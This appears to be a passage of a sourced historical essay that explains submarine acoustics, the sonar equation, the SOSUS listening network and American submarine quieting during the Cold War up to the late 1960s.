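# The American lead in submarine quieting and detection during the Cold War, and how espionage and illegal exports helped to end it

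## How a submarine is heard, and what noise costs it

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union searched for each other's nuclear-powered submarines mainly by listening. From about 1960 to 1980, the US Navy did this far better. It could hear Soviet nuclear submarines at long range, under some conditions across an ocean basin, while its own submarines were hard to hear. By the mid-1980s, the best Soviet submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and the United States had lost most of its lead.

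Two leaks came to light in the same years. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had been selling Moscow the secret settings of American cipher machines since 1967. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the Soviet Union with computer-guided machine tools for cutting propellers. Those sales broke the rules of CoCom, the informal committee (1949–1994) in which Western governments agreed which goods to withhold from communist states. People have argued ever since about how much of the Soviet improvement either leak explains, and the dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of acoustics.

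Navies listen for submarines because sea water blocks almost every other signal. According to a naval weapons textbook on the site of the Federation of American Scientists, light carries only tens of metres under water and very-low-frequency radio about 10 metres. A submarine's disturbance of the earth's magnetic field fades out within several hundred metres. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second and can cross an ocean. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, while passive sonar only listens, using underwater microphones (hydrophones). Miasnikov (1994), in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?*, points out that a submarine using active sonar reveals its presence, so crews normally rely on passive sonar and keep active sonar for special occasions, such as fixing a target's position just before firing.

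### Where the noise comes from

Submarines make two kinds of sound. Broadband noise covers many frequencies at once, like the rush of a waterfall. A tonal is a steady sound at one frequency from a particular rotating part. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, traces broadband noise mainly to water flowing over the hull and cavitation at the propeller, and tonals to machinery such as pumps, generators and gears.

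Cavitation occurs when a fast propeller blade lowers the pressure behind it so far that the water there turns to vapour, forming bubbles that collapse with a loud, continuous hiss as the pressure returns. It begins at the blade tips, which move fastest, and spreads across the blade as the shaft speeds up. The weight of the water overhead resists the bubbles, so a captain who wants to move fast and quietly goes deep. According to the Federation of American Scientists textbook, the square of the shaft speed at which cavitation starts, divided by the depth, is constant. A propeller that starts to cavitate at 50 revolutions per minute at 15 feet can therefore reach 100 at 60 feet before cavitating.

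Writers disagree about flow noise. The textbook treats it as a problem almost entirely for the ship's own sonar, because the turbulence disturbs hydrophones on the hull but sends little sound far away. Miasnikov argues in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* that flow noise is the main sound a submarine radiates at a transit speed of about 15 knots, and that it grows with the sixth power of speed, so doubling the speed would add 18 decibels. The disagreement hardly matters at patrol speeds of 8 knots or less, because machinery and the propeller are louder.

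Many parts of a nuclear submarine's machinery produce tonals. The reactor heats water, pumps circulate it, and the heat raises steam to spin a turbine. The turbine turns much faster than a propeller should, so reduction gears slow the rotation. Each of these parts vibrates at its own rate, and the vibration passes through its mountings into the hull, which radiates it into the water as sound. Engineers can interrupt that path by rafting, which means mounting the machinery on a sprung platform. A diesel submarine is loud when its engine runs and much quieter on its battery. Early nuclear submarines had no such quiet periods because, as Cote explains, the coolant pumps ran whenever the reactor was producing power.

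Tonals can help identify a submarine. Miasnikov notes that Russian submarines have a line at 50 hertz (cycles per second) and American ones at 60, the frequencies of their electric generators. Early nuclear boats also produced tones at multiples of those frequencies. The full set of lines differs from one submarine to the next, and listeners who have recorded it before can sometimes identify the vessel. Good workmanship weakens the lines. Miasnikov cites specialists who said that improving the tolerance of the teeth in the main gears from 0.1 to 0.01 millimetres lowered a submarine's noise by 30 to 40 decibels. That is a surprisingly large reduction for one component, and he gives no measurements to support it, but more precise gears certainly do make a submarine quieter.

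The propeller makes tonals too, even when it is turning too slowly to cavitate. A paper in the *Twenty-First Symposium on Naval Hydrodynamics* (1997) describes the cause. Fins and other fittings upstream disturb the water, and each blade gets a small jolt as it passes through the disturbed patch. The jolts come at the number of blades times the revolutions per second. For a seven-bladed propeller at 100 revolutions per minute:

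7 × 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 11.7 hertz

This sound, called the blade-rate tonal, lies below the range of normal human hearing and gives a listener a clue to the speed of the shaft. It is hard to get rid of, since a submarine under way has to turn its propeller.

### Why low tones carry

Sound weakens with distance mainly because it spreads out and the water absorbs it. Absorption rises roughly with the square of the frequency. By the formula in the Federation of American Scientists textbook, a sound at 10,000 hertz loses about 1 decibel per kilometre to absorption, or 100 decibels over 100 kilometres. A tone at 100 hertz loses less than 1 decibel over the same distance. Every 10 decibels lost is a tenfold drop in intensity, so absorption removes almost all of the higher sound but little of the lower one.

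Spreading depends on the shape of the space that the sound fills. In open water it expands as a sphere, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. The deep ocean often prevents this, because sound travels more slowly in colder water and faster under higher pressure. The temperature usually falls with depth until about 1,000 metres, and the speed of sound falls with it. Below that the temperature barely changes while the pressure keeps rising, so the speed climbs again. Sound is therefore slowest in a layer around that depth. Since sound always bends towards slower water, a ray that strays above or below the layer curves back towards it.

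This layer is the deep sound channel. Sound inside it spreads outwards like a widening cylinder, with little loss at the surface or the seabed, so its intensity falls only in proportion to distance. Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel, who discovered the channel, published their test in 1948. In their summary, which Cote reprints, they set off four pounds of TNT at a depth of about 4,000 feet and judged that the signal would probably carry 10,000 miles. Three suitably placed stations could locate the explosion to within a mile by comparing arrival times.

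A submarine is far quieter than a bomb, and its sound does not always enter the deep sound channel well. Sound from a vessel near the surface tends to stay and fade in the warm mixed layer at the top, and only the steeper rays reach the deep water. Even so, the low-frequency tones from a submarine's machinery and propeller are the part of its noise most likely to reach a distant listener.

### Pulling a tone out of the background

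The National Academies' *Ocean Noise and Marine Mammals* (2003) attributes the sea's background noise mainly to natural sources below 5 hertz and above a few hundred hertz. Distant ships produce much of the noise between those frequencies, where submarine tonals lie. A faint tone from far away is much quieter than this background by the time it reaches the hydrophone, and listeners have two ways of recovering it.

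One way to pick out a submarine's sound from the surrounding noise is to use a long array of hydrophones. The operator adds their outputs together, delaying each so that sound from one chosen direction lines up. Noise from other directions is out of step and partly cancels. Miasnikov gives the ideal improvement as 10 log N decibels for N hydrophones, so 100 of them gain 20 decibels. But hydrophones less than about half a wavelength apart pick up much the same noise, so crowding more of them together helps little. At 11.7 hertz, a wavelength in sea water is about 128 metres, so the useful spacing is about 64 metres. The bow sonar of an American Los Angeles-class submarine packs 1,241 hydrophones onto a sphere about four metres across, yet Miasnikov rates it as inefficient below 200 hertz, where machinery tonals are strongest. Low frequencies need long arrays, which a submarine can tow on a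 cable or a navy can lay on the seabed, as the Americans did with SOSUS, their network of fixed hydrophone arrays.

The other way is to use a narrow frequency filter. Broadband noise spreads its energy over the whole spectrum, so a filter that passes only a narrow band removes most of the noise but keeps all the energy of a tonal within that band. Random noise also averages out over time to a steady level, and Cote describes the operator's task as telling that level, *x*, from the slightly higher *x* + *y* that appears when a tone is present. In the formula that Miasnikov uses, making the filter ten times narrower gains 5 decibels, and listening ten times longer gains another 5. With a filter a tenth of a hertz wide and 1,000 seconds of listening, an operator could detect a tone about one-twentieth as strong as the noise in a one-hertz band. He would catch about three-quarters of the tones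 present and raise a false alarm once in 10,000 trials.

Filters narrower than about a tenth of a hertz are pointless, because the ocean spreads even a pure tone at least that widely. Listening for longer also has limits, because the submarine is moving. At 8 knots, it travels about four kilometres in 1,000 seconds.

### The passive sonar equation

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic. In the form that DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example* uses, the strength of a signal above the noise is SL − TL − (NL − AG), and for a detection it has to reach a threshold, DT:

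SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

SL is the source level, the loudness of the submarine one metre away. TL is the transmission loss, how much the sound weakens on its way to the receiver. NL is the noise level at the receiver and AG is the array gain, so the bracket gives the noise that remains after the array gain is subtracted. DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must exceed that remaining noise for an operator to detect it with a stated reliability, often half the time. All five are in decibels, so they can be added and subtracted instead of multiplied and divided.

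In an illustrative case, a submarine has a source level of 140 decibels, the noise level is 75, the array gain is 15 and the threshold is 5. The array lowers the effective noise to 60, so the sound can lose 140 − 60 − 5 = 75 decibels on its way and still be detected. The range calculation assumes that the sound spreads as a sphere for the first kilometre and as a cylinder after that, and it ignores absorption. Spherical spreading reduces the level by 20 log *r* decibels, with *r* in metres, which is 60 decibels at one kilometre. Cylindrical spreading reduces it by another 10 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance, so the remaining 15 decibels allow the distance to increase by a factor of about 32, giving a range of about 32 kilometres.

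Now make the submarine quieter and change nothing else.

| Source level | Tolerable loss | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| 140 dB | 75 dB | about 32 km |
| 130 dB | 65 dB | about 3.2 km |
| 120 dB | 55 dB | about 560 m |

The first 10 decibels of quieting cut the detection range tenfold. The next 10 cut it by a slightly smaller factor, because the sound then becomes undetectable within the first kilometre, where it spreads as a sphere. Using more realistic conditions, Miasnikov similarly finds that a submarine ten times quieter is detectable at almost a tenth of the range.

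The two ends of the table are realistic. Miasnikov models a "noisy" submarine at 140 decibels, a "quiet" one at 120 and a "very quiet" one at 100. NATO gave Soviet submarine classes its own names, mostly letters of the radio alphabet and later Russian words. Victor was a type of attack submarine (built to hunt ships and other submarines), Delta was a family of missile submarines (which carry nuclear ballistic missiles), and Akula, "shark", was a newer attack submarine. Miasnikov estimates 140 to 145 decibels for the Hotel, the first Soviet nuclear missile submarine, 120 for the last of the Deltas and 110 for the Akula. The true figures are secret, and his estimates rest partly on an assumption that each new missile submarine was about 5 decibels quieter than the one before. They can therefore show roughly where the classes stood, but they are poor evidence of how fast Soviet submarines became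 quieter.

Those estimates apply to a submarine moving slowly. Miasnikov estimates that the same vessel is 15 to 20 decibels louder in transit than in its quietest state, and that wear adds about 5 decibels over its service life. A "quiet" submarine moving fast is then nearly as easy to hear as a "noisy" one moving slowly, so the first drawback of noise is that a submarine has to move slowly to stay hidden.

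Real conditions are also more complicated than the example, and a submarine's detection range varies with the weather, the depth of the sea and the depth of the vessels. For a towed array in the deep ocean, Miasnikov thinks several hundred kilometres is realistic against a noisy submarine, and one to two kilometres is about the best possible against a very quiet one. A quiet submarine can be detected at 10 to 20 kilometres when both vessels are in the surface layer, but at only one to three when both are beneath it. Ranges are shorter in shallow seas, where wind noise is higher and long arrays are awkward to tow.

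### A noisy submarine is also a deaf one

The noise level in the equation includes the noise of the listener's own ship. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), the earlier web edition of Cote's history, recounts that escort ships hunting German U-boats with hydrophones in the First World War had to stop completely, or their own noise drowned out the target. Modern ships have the same problem. The US Navy training text *Division Officer Training* (Federation of American Scientists) describes how a single machinery vibration travels through the hull into the sea, where an enemy may hear it, and through the ship's structure to its own sensors, where it masks the enemy's sound.

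Quieting therefore makes a submarine both harder to detect and better able to detect others. Suppose, again for illustration, that a submarine's own noise at its hydrophones is 10 decibels above the noise of the sea, and that its builders cut both this noise and the sound the submarine radiates by 10 decibels. An opponent's detection range against it falls to a tenth, as in the table. Its own noise now equals that of the sea, so the total background at its hydrophones drops by about 7 decibels. With cylindrical spreading, its crew can hear the same opponent about five times as far away as before. Further quieting would improve the crew's hearing less, because even silencing the submarine completely would lower the background by only another 3 decibels, but each further decibel would still make the submarine harder to find.

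This double effect lies behind the term *acoustic advantage*, the ability to detect an opponent's submarine at a longer range than it can detect yours. Cote gives an early example. A Soviet diesel submarine on a long passage had to run its engine just below the surface, drawing air through a pipe, at about 8 knots, which was fast enough at that depth for the propeller to cavitate. An American submarine waiting deep in its path on battery power had no engine running and did not cavitate, so it heard the Soviet submarine from far off and was itself very hard to hear. When neither side's submarines can reliably detect the other's first, the two sides are at *acoustic parity*.

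### What it meant for nuclear deterrence

An attack submarine that lost a contest of this kind could be sunk. The stakes were larger for a missile submarine. Governments put nuclear missiles in submarines because an enemy who strikes first knows where to find airfields and missile silos, but cannot hit a vessel it cannot find. The hidden submarines can then strike back, and that prospect is supposed to deter the first strike. This reasoning fails if an enemy submarine is following close behind. According to Miasnikov, an attack submarine could trail a missile submarine and, once ordered, destroy it before it launched.

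Cote quotes the American national policy in force at the start of the Kennedy administration, which made "the capability to attack prior to launch" the main protection against submarine-launched missiles until an active defence existed. The policy also called for a surveillance system that could detect and track submarines within missile range of North America.

Following a submarine is harder than finding it. Miasnikov stresses that the pursuer has to know the target's direction and distance for days or weeks while staying far enough back to remain unheard. It needs a band of distances at which it can hear the target but the target's crew cannot hear it. With the numbers in the table and equally good sonar on both submarines, a pursuer at 120 decibels behind a target at 140 has a band more than 31 kilometres wide. If the target is also at 120, both crews hear each other at the same 560 metres,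 so there is no such band. The pursuer has then either lost the trail or come close enough to risk a collision.

Missile submarines still carry a large share of the nuclear warheads of the United States, Russia and China. Whether new sensors and uncrewed vehicles could expose them is an open question. Stefanick (2025) examines it for all three countries in *Undersea nuclear forces*.

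## How the United States got ahead, 1945–1967

At the end of the Second World War, Germany was bringing into service the Type XXI, a submarine that the Allies had no good way of catching. Earlier U-boats travelled mostly on the surface, where aircraft could find them by radar. The Type XXI had a bigger battery, a streamlined hull and a snorkel, which was a tube that let the diesel engine draw air while the submarine stayed just below the surface. It could cross an ocean with little more than the top of the snorkel above water, and it was fast enough underwater to escape from escort ships after an attack. It came too late to affect the war, but American, British and Soviet forces all acquired examples.

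The US Navy expected the Soviet Union to build large numbers of submarines modeled on the German Type XXI. According to Cote, naval intelligence forecast in 1946 that the Soviets would have 300 of them by 1950, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, considered the problem as serious as atomic attack. The forecast was badly wrong. The chapter on these years in *Red Perimeter Defeated* (Haas, 2020), a dissertation on the naval rivalry, is titled "The interdiction threat that never was". Between 1949 and 1958 the Soviet Navy commissioned only 21 of the Zulu class, its true equivalent of the Type XXI. It also commissioned 236 Whiskeys, but these were smaller boats meant more for coastal waters, and they had no snorkels until the mid-1950s.

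The fear still shaped American research. At first the Navy improved what it already had, and by 1950 a new airborne radar had recovered much of the range lost to the snorkel. Scientists on Project Hartwell, a 1950 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that a moderate Soviet effort to camouflage the snorkel could seriously cut the radar's range, and that the submarine would eventually win out over radar. They also discussed listening for snorkelling submarines, perhaps from as far as 100 miles away.

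Listening looked promising because American crews had discovered by luck, in exercises soon after the war, that snorkelling submarines were very loud. Ordinary wartime submarines, hovering on battery power, could hear them at 10 to 15 miles. In 1949 the Navy set up a group to work out how submarines could hunt other submarines. In 1952 it received K-1, the first of three small submarines built for the purpose. K-1 had a large low-frequency hydrophone array in its bow.

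Off Bermuda that year, K-1 detected a snorkelling submarine 30 miles away. K-1's captain was used to detection ranges of 4,000 to 10,000 yards (about two to five nautical miles), so he kept his crew at battle stations for five hours, expecting the target to pass at any minute. According to Cote's account, the party tracking it included Lieutenant Jimmy Carter, K-1's engineer and a future president.

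K-1 had benefited from a convergence zone. In deep water, some of the sound from a vessel near the surface travels down, bends back up and converges near the surface 25 to 30 miles away. This repeats at the same interval farther out, so the noise is strongest in a series of rings around the vessel. A listener inside one of these rings can hear a vessel that he might miss at half the distance.

### What Nautilus changed

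The US Navy's first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, easily beat the defences in its early exercises in 1955. In one exercise it ran at 24 knots and made simulated attacks on 16 ships. On one occasion it chased an aircraft carrier group steaming almost directly away at 20 knots, covered 219 nautical miles in just over ten hours to get into position, and attacked. Sixteen hours later it "hit" a lone destroyer 240 miles away.

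Radar was useless against a submarine that never had to snorkel. Nautilus moved too fast for active sonar operators to hold it in their beams, and it could outrun torpedoes designed to hit diesel submarines moving at 8 knots. It had undone most of the previous ten years' progress in antisubmarine warfare, and the Soviet Navy would presumably have nuclear submarines before long.

Nautilus had a weakness in its pumps and gears, which made noise continuously, whereas a diesel submarine could be heard only for short periods. Passive sonar, which had been one of several ways to counter the Type XXI, became the main way to counter nuclear submarines. In September 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, decided that all future American submarines would be nuclear, so the whole submarine fleet would have the same weakness unless the boats could be made quieter.

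### How SOSUS worked

The Navy had already begun to build a network for listening across an ocean. Bell Telephone Laboratories started the work in late 1950 for the Office of Naval Research. The test site was off Eleuthera in the Bahamas, and accounts differ slightly on what was there in 1951. A chronology from the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association, a veterans' group for the network, lists only a six-hydrophone test array for that year. The first full-size array followed in January 1952, according to Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *The Cold War*. It had 40 hydrophones in a 1,000-foot line on the seabed, at a depth of 1,440 feet.

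The tests went well enough that the Navy decided in 1952 to line the whole east coast with such arrays. In 1954 it added the Pacific coast and Hawaii. Both sets were complete by 1958, and a station at Argentia in Newfoundland followed in 1959.

Engineers laid the array's cable roughly at right angles to the direction they wanted to listen in, preferably at the depth of the deep sound channel. The array had 40 hydrophones spread over 1,000 feet, about 7.8 metres apart. That spacing is half a wavelength at just under 100 hertz, so the array could make full use of all 40 at about that frequency. The equipment combined the hydrophones' signals into a set of beams, each pointing in a different direction.

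The width of a beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the array. For a 50-hertz tone, with a wavelength of 30 metres, that gives:

30 ÷ 305 ≈ 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees

The beam is about 24 degrees wide for a blade-rate tonal at 11.7 hertz, so the tones that travelled furthest gave the poorest bearings. With a straight line of hydrophones, operators also could not tell whether a sound came from one side or from the mirror-image direction on the other. During the 1960s and 1970s, engineers reduced this ambiguity by splitting some cables into two or three shorter arrays that faced different ways.

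The cable ran ashore to a station the Navy called a Naval Facility, where the signals went through narrow frequency filters. The Navy named this method LOFAR and first evaluated it at Eleuthera in June 1952. Each beam of each array had its own analyser, which drew the strength of every frequency on moving paper. Random noise appeared as grey speckle, while a steady tone built up into a line. A history published by the Naval Submarine League describes large rooms filled with hundreds of these machines, running day and night. The network eventually needed more than twenty stations and several thousand people.

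In the experiments that led to SOSUS, researchers had detected the broadband cavitation noise of surface ships at about 100 miles. With narrowband filters, the same arrays could sometimes detect a vessel across an entire ocean basin. The pattern of lines also helped operators judge a vessel's type and speed.

Locating a submarine took at least two arrays. Each gave a bearing, and the submarine lay near the point where the bearings crossed. Staff at regional evaluation centres triangulated the position, added other evidence such as bearings on intercepted radio messages, and then sent ships, submarines or patrol aircraft to a "submarine probability area".

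These areas could be large. At 1,000 kilometres, a 6-degree beam is about 100 kilometres wide, so two beams crossing at right angles enclose about 10,000 square kilometres. At 3,000 kilometres they enclose about 90,000, roughly the area of Portugal. An operator could narrow the area by comparing the strength of a tone in neighbouring beams, but the area was larger if the bearings crossed at a shallow angle. Someone then had to go there and search while the submarine kept moving.

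False alarms were also common, and Cote writes that crews spent considerable time pursuing merchant ships and marine life. The network was much less useful against diesel submarines, which vanished from the paper traces when they stopped snorkelling. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet diesel submarines reached the Caribbean area largely unnoticed. Cote writes that nobody detected them until they met the American ships already there. A Naval Submarine League article on SOSUS credits the network with finding one of them, which patrol aircraft then hunted. The two accounts may be compatible, since a detection near Cuba would have come long after the submarines left home, and neither suggests that the network gave early warning.

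### Two early detections

In 1961 operators at the east coast stations continuously tracked the nuclear-powered USS George Washington, the first American submarine built to carry ballistic missiles, as it crossed the Atlantic to the United Kingdom on one of its early patrols. In July 1962 the station on Barbados made the network's first detection of a Soviet nuclear submarine, which was passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The sound had travelled more than 6,000 kilometres, which took over an hour.

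The sonar equation allows detection at such a distance. Suppose the submarine put out 160 decibels, about what Miasnikov's estimates imply for an early Soviet missile submarine in transit. With spherical spreading for the first kilometre and cylindrical spreading after that, the sound loses about 98 decibels over 6,000 kilometres and arrives at 62. At 50 hertz, an array of this length effectively lowers the noise by about 13 decibels, from 75 to 62, the same level as the tone. An operator with a narrow filter and enough time can detect a tone one-twentieth as strong as the noise. Real losses would be higher, because undersea ridges block some of the sound and the water absorbs a little of it, but there was still a comfortable margin.

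Both stories come from a history of the SOSUS programme that Cote cites. The Naval Submarine League article repeats them but relies on his book, so it does not confirm them independently. A programme's own history is also more likely to record its successes than its failures. The detections show what the network could do at its best, but give little indication of how often it performed that well.

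The first Soviet nuclear submarines were easy targets. The Soviet Navy deployed 55 of them between 1958 and 1968, in three classes that Western navies called Hotel, Echo and November. Each had two reactors, a double hull that made a lot of flow noise at speed, and two fast-turning propellers that cavitated loudly. Their machinery was fixed directly to the hull, as it was on USS George Washington.

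### Making Thresher quiet

In 1956 the members of Project Nobska, a National Academy of Sciences study, warned that nuclear power was not necessarily the best choice for American submarines until it was made quiet. They suggested building a trial submarine with quietness as the top priority.

The Navy tried two approaches. In one, used for Tullibee, completed in 1960, designers eliminated the reduction gears, a major source of noise. The turbine instead drove a generator, which powered an electric motor that turned the propeller. To keep the submarine small and cheap, they gave it a reactor plant of 2,500 horsepower, compared with 15,000 in the fast Skipjack class. Tullibee could barely make 20 knots, while the Skipjacks reputedly exceeded 30. But it was excellent at passive detection, and the Atlantic Fleet's annual report for 1960–61 credited it with detections at more than 100 miles.

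The Navy soon decided it wanted one type of submarine that could do everything. Thresher, commissioned in 1961, kept the 15,000-horsepower plant and its gears. To keep the vibration away from the hull, its designers used rafting, which meant mounting all or most of the rotating machinery on one sprung platform.

The physics is that of a weight on a spring. Such a weight has a natural frequency at which it bounces, and vibration much faster than that hardly gets through, because the spring gives before the structure beneath it moves. In the simplest case, for vibration well above the natural frequency, the fraction of the force that reaches the other side is

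1 ÷ ((*f* ÷ *f*₀)² − 1)

where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *f*₀ the natural frequency of the mounting. If the platform bounces at 5 hertz, only about one part in 99 of a 50-hertz vibration gets across, a reduction of 40 decibels. A real hull bends and a real platform twists, so the benefit is smaller. Vibration below about 7 hertz gets no reduction at all, and near 5 hertz the springs make it worse.

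Springs help only if no rigid part connects the raft to the hull, because it would carry vibration past them. A steam plant needs sea water for cooling, so the pipes that carried it had to flex while withstanding the pressure of the sea, which at 300 metres is about 30 times atmospheric pressure. This created what Cote calls "fiendish" engineering problems.

Rafting did not quiet the propeller, which sits outside the hull. Experiments in the early 1950s with Albacore, a teardrop-shaped test submarine, had shown how to reach high underwater speed with a single propeller, and the Skipjacks and Thresher used the same arrangement. Although the Americans had adopted it for speed, it also helped with noise. One large propeller can give the same push as two small ones at fewer revolutions, so the submarine can go faster before the propeller cavitates. A slower propeller still makes a blade-rate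 tonal, however, and listeners found one during Thresher's early trials.

The raft, its springs and the clearance around them took up room, so Thresher needed a larger hull than a Skipjack. It was also more expensive and, with the same power, a few knots slower. The Navy accepted similar drawbacks for the sake of quietness in the Sturgeon class, whose first boat entered service in 1967 and which was larger, quieter and slower than Thresher's class. Some of the extra space held better sonar and equipment for intercepting radio signals, which later made the class well suited to trailing Soviet submarines.

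The Navy went further with the experimental Narwhal, laid down in January 1966 under strict limits on who could see the work. At low power, its reactor could circulate coolant by natural convection, without pumps. The War Zone's *How The Experimental USS Narwhal Ended Up Being The Navy's Stealthiest Nuclear Submarine* describes scoops that used the boat's own motion to push cooling water through the engine room, so it could run without seawater pumps. Narwhal displaced 5,300 tons, compared with about 4,300 for Thresher.

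The Navy had few submarines of this quality at first. In the early 1960s the shipyards mainly built missile submarines, which had national priority. As late as 1965, the Navy had 24 nuclear attack submarines and 48 diesel submarines for hunting other submarines. The American lead over the Soviet Navy was wide by then, but much of it depended on a few new boats and the seabed network.

### Hunting their own submarines

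When the east coast stations tracked George Washington, they showed that SOSUS worked, but also that an American missile submarine could be tracked by its noise, which was a serious fault in the deterrent. The Soviet Union had no equally good listening network in the Atlantic, but American designers could not assume that would last, so they set out to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect.

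This put two groups of American engineers in competition. The quieting work centred on the David Taylor Model Basin in Maryland, where the Navy tested hull designs. Research on SOSUS took place at Bell Laboratories, Columbia University's Hudson Laboratories, Scripps and Woods Hole. The SOSUS researchers needed increasingly quiet submarines to practise on so they could stay ahead of a future Soviet fleet, and the designers needed to learn from them which sounds still escaped.

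The exchange revealed Thresher's blade-rate tonal, as well as problems in submarines already in service. Operators often noticed a new spike in the spectrum of an American boat, in some cases caused by wear in a particular piece of machinery. Engineers could then use the spike's frequency to find the worn part. The same fault in a Soviet submarine might have persisted for years, unless the Soviet navy had a comparable way of hearing it.

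The Navy kept working to quiet its submarines after they entered service. Thresher went into the Portsmouth yard in July 1962 and was due out the following January. According to the U.S. Navy, the yard kept it longer mainly to make further changes to quiet its machinery. The submarine sank with everyone aboard on 10 April 1963, during trials after leaving the yard. The programme continued with its sister boats, and measurement became routine. In May 1970 the Sturgeon-class submarine Finback spent ten days on acoustic trials. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Finback II (SSN-670)* describes it gliding past fixed hydrophones under various conditions. The recordings could expose faults in its quieting and helped sonar operators distinguish its sound from that of other vessels.

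American planners had another reason to treat their own submarines as the enemy. They tended to assume that the Soviet Union would one day build submarines as good as the newest American ones, and in its usual large numbers. For years this assumption was too pessimistic. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, told Congress in March 1965 that practice against American submarines had perhaps been harder than fighting a real enemy would be.

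### "No real magic"

A month earlier, Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, had told the House Armed Services Committee that the Navy gained its lead in quieting by "looking at every piece of machinery, how it was mounted", and at connections such as cooling pipes that could carry noise outside. Big jumps had been rare, and most of the gain had come from a series of small improvements.

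A committee member asked whether the Soviets would take the same steps, and Morse said yes. He explained that the technology involved "no secrets or no real magic," although turning it into engineering practice was not necessarily easy and had taken the Americans many stages.

He was speaking at a hearing about the defence budget, where an official has good reason to argue that keeping a lead requires more money, but no reason to describe a secret technique. His answer still fits what is known of the work. Springs, flexible pipes and accurate gears were familiar to any mechanical engineer. It was hard to apply them to hundreds of parts at once, because when the loudest machine falls silent the next loudest can be heard. A badly cut gear or a pipe clamped too tightly can undo much of the benefit of an expensive raft. Quieting therefore depended on the working habits of the people who made,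 fitted and inspected the parts, as well as on the designers, and a foreign navy could not acquire those habits by copying a drawing.

"No secrets" was not literally true, since even the name SOSUS was highly classified, as was much of the information about how loud each submarine was. Morse himself said the Navy would not have made the progress it did without good measurements of its own submarines and the knowledge, from its own anti-submarine work, that noise was a submarine's main weakness. A Soviet designer could learn from the open literature how to mount a pump on springs, but not that American operators had heard a submarine like his from Barbados, or which of its machines they had heard.

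Cote concludes that the lead was "evanescent" and that the Soviets would quickly catch up if the Americans relaxed. Morse's evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A rival that had to take the same long series of small steps might need many years, even after deciding to try. But nothing in the technology prevented one from catching up, and Morse would not promise the committee that Soviet progress would be as gradual as American progress had been.

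## Using the lead while hiding it, 1960–1978

During the 1960s, the US Navy built its plans against Soviet submarines around a few stretches of water that they had to cross. Most Soviet nuclear submarines were based in the western Soviet Union, and their early missiles could not reach the United States from there. A submarine bound for the Atlantic first passed between northern Norway and Bear Island, then went through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. According to a Russian history of the country's nuclear forces, quoted in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013), a missile submarine travelled about 3,700 nautical miles to its patrol area, which took 11 to 13 days at 12 to 14 knots. The Russian writers believe American forces had their best chance of finding it during this voyage.

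The Navy's plan was to place barriers across these passages. In an earlier version, American submarines would have waited in a line at intervals of twice their sonar range, so that the circles they could search just touched. The number of submarines needed is

width of the passage ÷ (2 × detection range)

which comes to ten for a passage of 600 kilometres and a range of 30. As Cote explains, the Navy could not keep such lines in place in peacetime, because submarines need repairs and crews need training and rest. It would have to form them when it had warning that Soviet submarines were coming, and the barriers themselves were one of the main ways of getting that warning.

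SOSUS solved this problem. Its arrays listened all the time and made the first detection, so the Navy needed only enough submarines and aircraft to follow up each contact. In 1965 the Navy decided to lay arrays in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and a station opened at Keflavik in Iceland the next year. By 1974 the network had 22 installations.

The main barriers alternated between zones for aircraft and zones for submarines. Aircrews had trouble communicating with submarines and telling friendly ones from hostile ones, so aircrews and submariners were both glad to work apart. Submarines operated alone in the far north, and aircraft did most of the work near friendly coasts. According to the naval historian Polmar and the submarine technologist Moore, Soviet submarines in a war would have had to cross the barriers to reach Allied convoys, and cross them again to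 get home and rearm. Supporters of the strategy accepted that the Allies would lose merchant ships early on, but assumed that the barriers would wear down the Soviet force.

Aircraft searched with sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that radio what they pick up. From the late 1950s, crews could apply the SOSUS stations' narrowband method to these buoys. A buoy could then pick up a submarine tens of miles away, and occasionally hundreds, but gave little idea of its direction. To locate the submarine, crews compared the arrival times of its broadband noise at pairs of buoys. This noise was detectable only at shorter range, so they often lost the target at that point. Vice Admiral Charles Martell, who became the Navy's chief adviser on anti-submarine warfare in 1964, gave priority to a buoy that could take a bearing on a tonal. With several of these buoys, a crew could find where the bearings crossed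 and fly there. They usually made a last check with a magnetic detector before releasing a torpedo.

### Trailing a missile submarine

In the late 1960s the Soviet Navy began sending a new missile submarine, which NATO called the Yankee, to patrol within range of the United States. Each Yankee carried 16 missiles, which could strike bomber bases and command centres with little warning. Until then, according to Polmar and Moore, Western naval strategists had thought of Soviet submarines mainly as a threat to shipping, like the U-boats. The US Navy now also wanted to track missile submarines on patrol, so that it could sink them promptly if war came.

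Operations usually began with a SOSUS detection. Staff ashore directed an attack submarine to meet the Yankee as it crossed a barrier, and the attack submarine then moved in behind it, in the rear arc that submariners call the baffles. A submarine with its main sonar in the bow hears poorly in that arc because its own hull, machinery and propeller get in the way. Even there, the pursuer had to stay fairly close, where the other crew was most likely to notice it.

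Passive sonar gives a target's direction but not its distance. A pursuing submarine can estimate the distance by steering to one side and measuring how much the bearing changes. If the target is 5 kilometres away, moving 500 metres across the line of sight changes the bearing by 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1 radian, or nearly 6 degrees. At 10 kilometres the change is only about 3 degrees. The target's own movement also changes the bearing, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre repeatedly to separate the two effects.

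Earlier American submarines could do this only with difficulty. The Sturgeon class made it routine because its large spherical bow sonar covered a much wider angle, both vertically and horizontally. Cote compares the change to taking off blinders.

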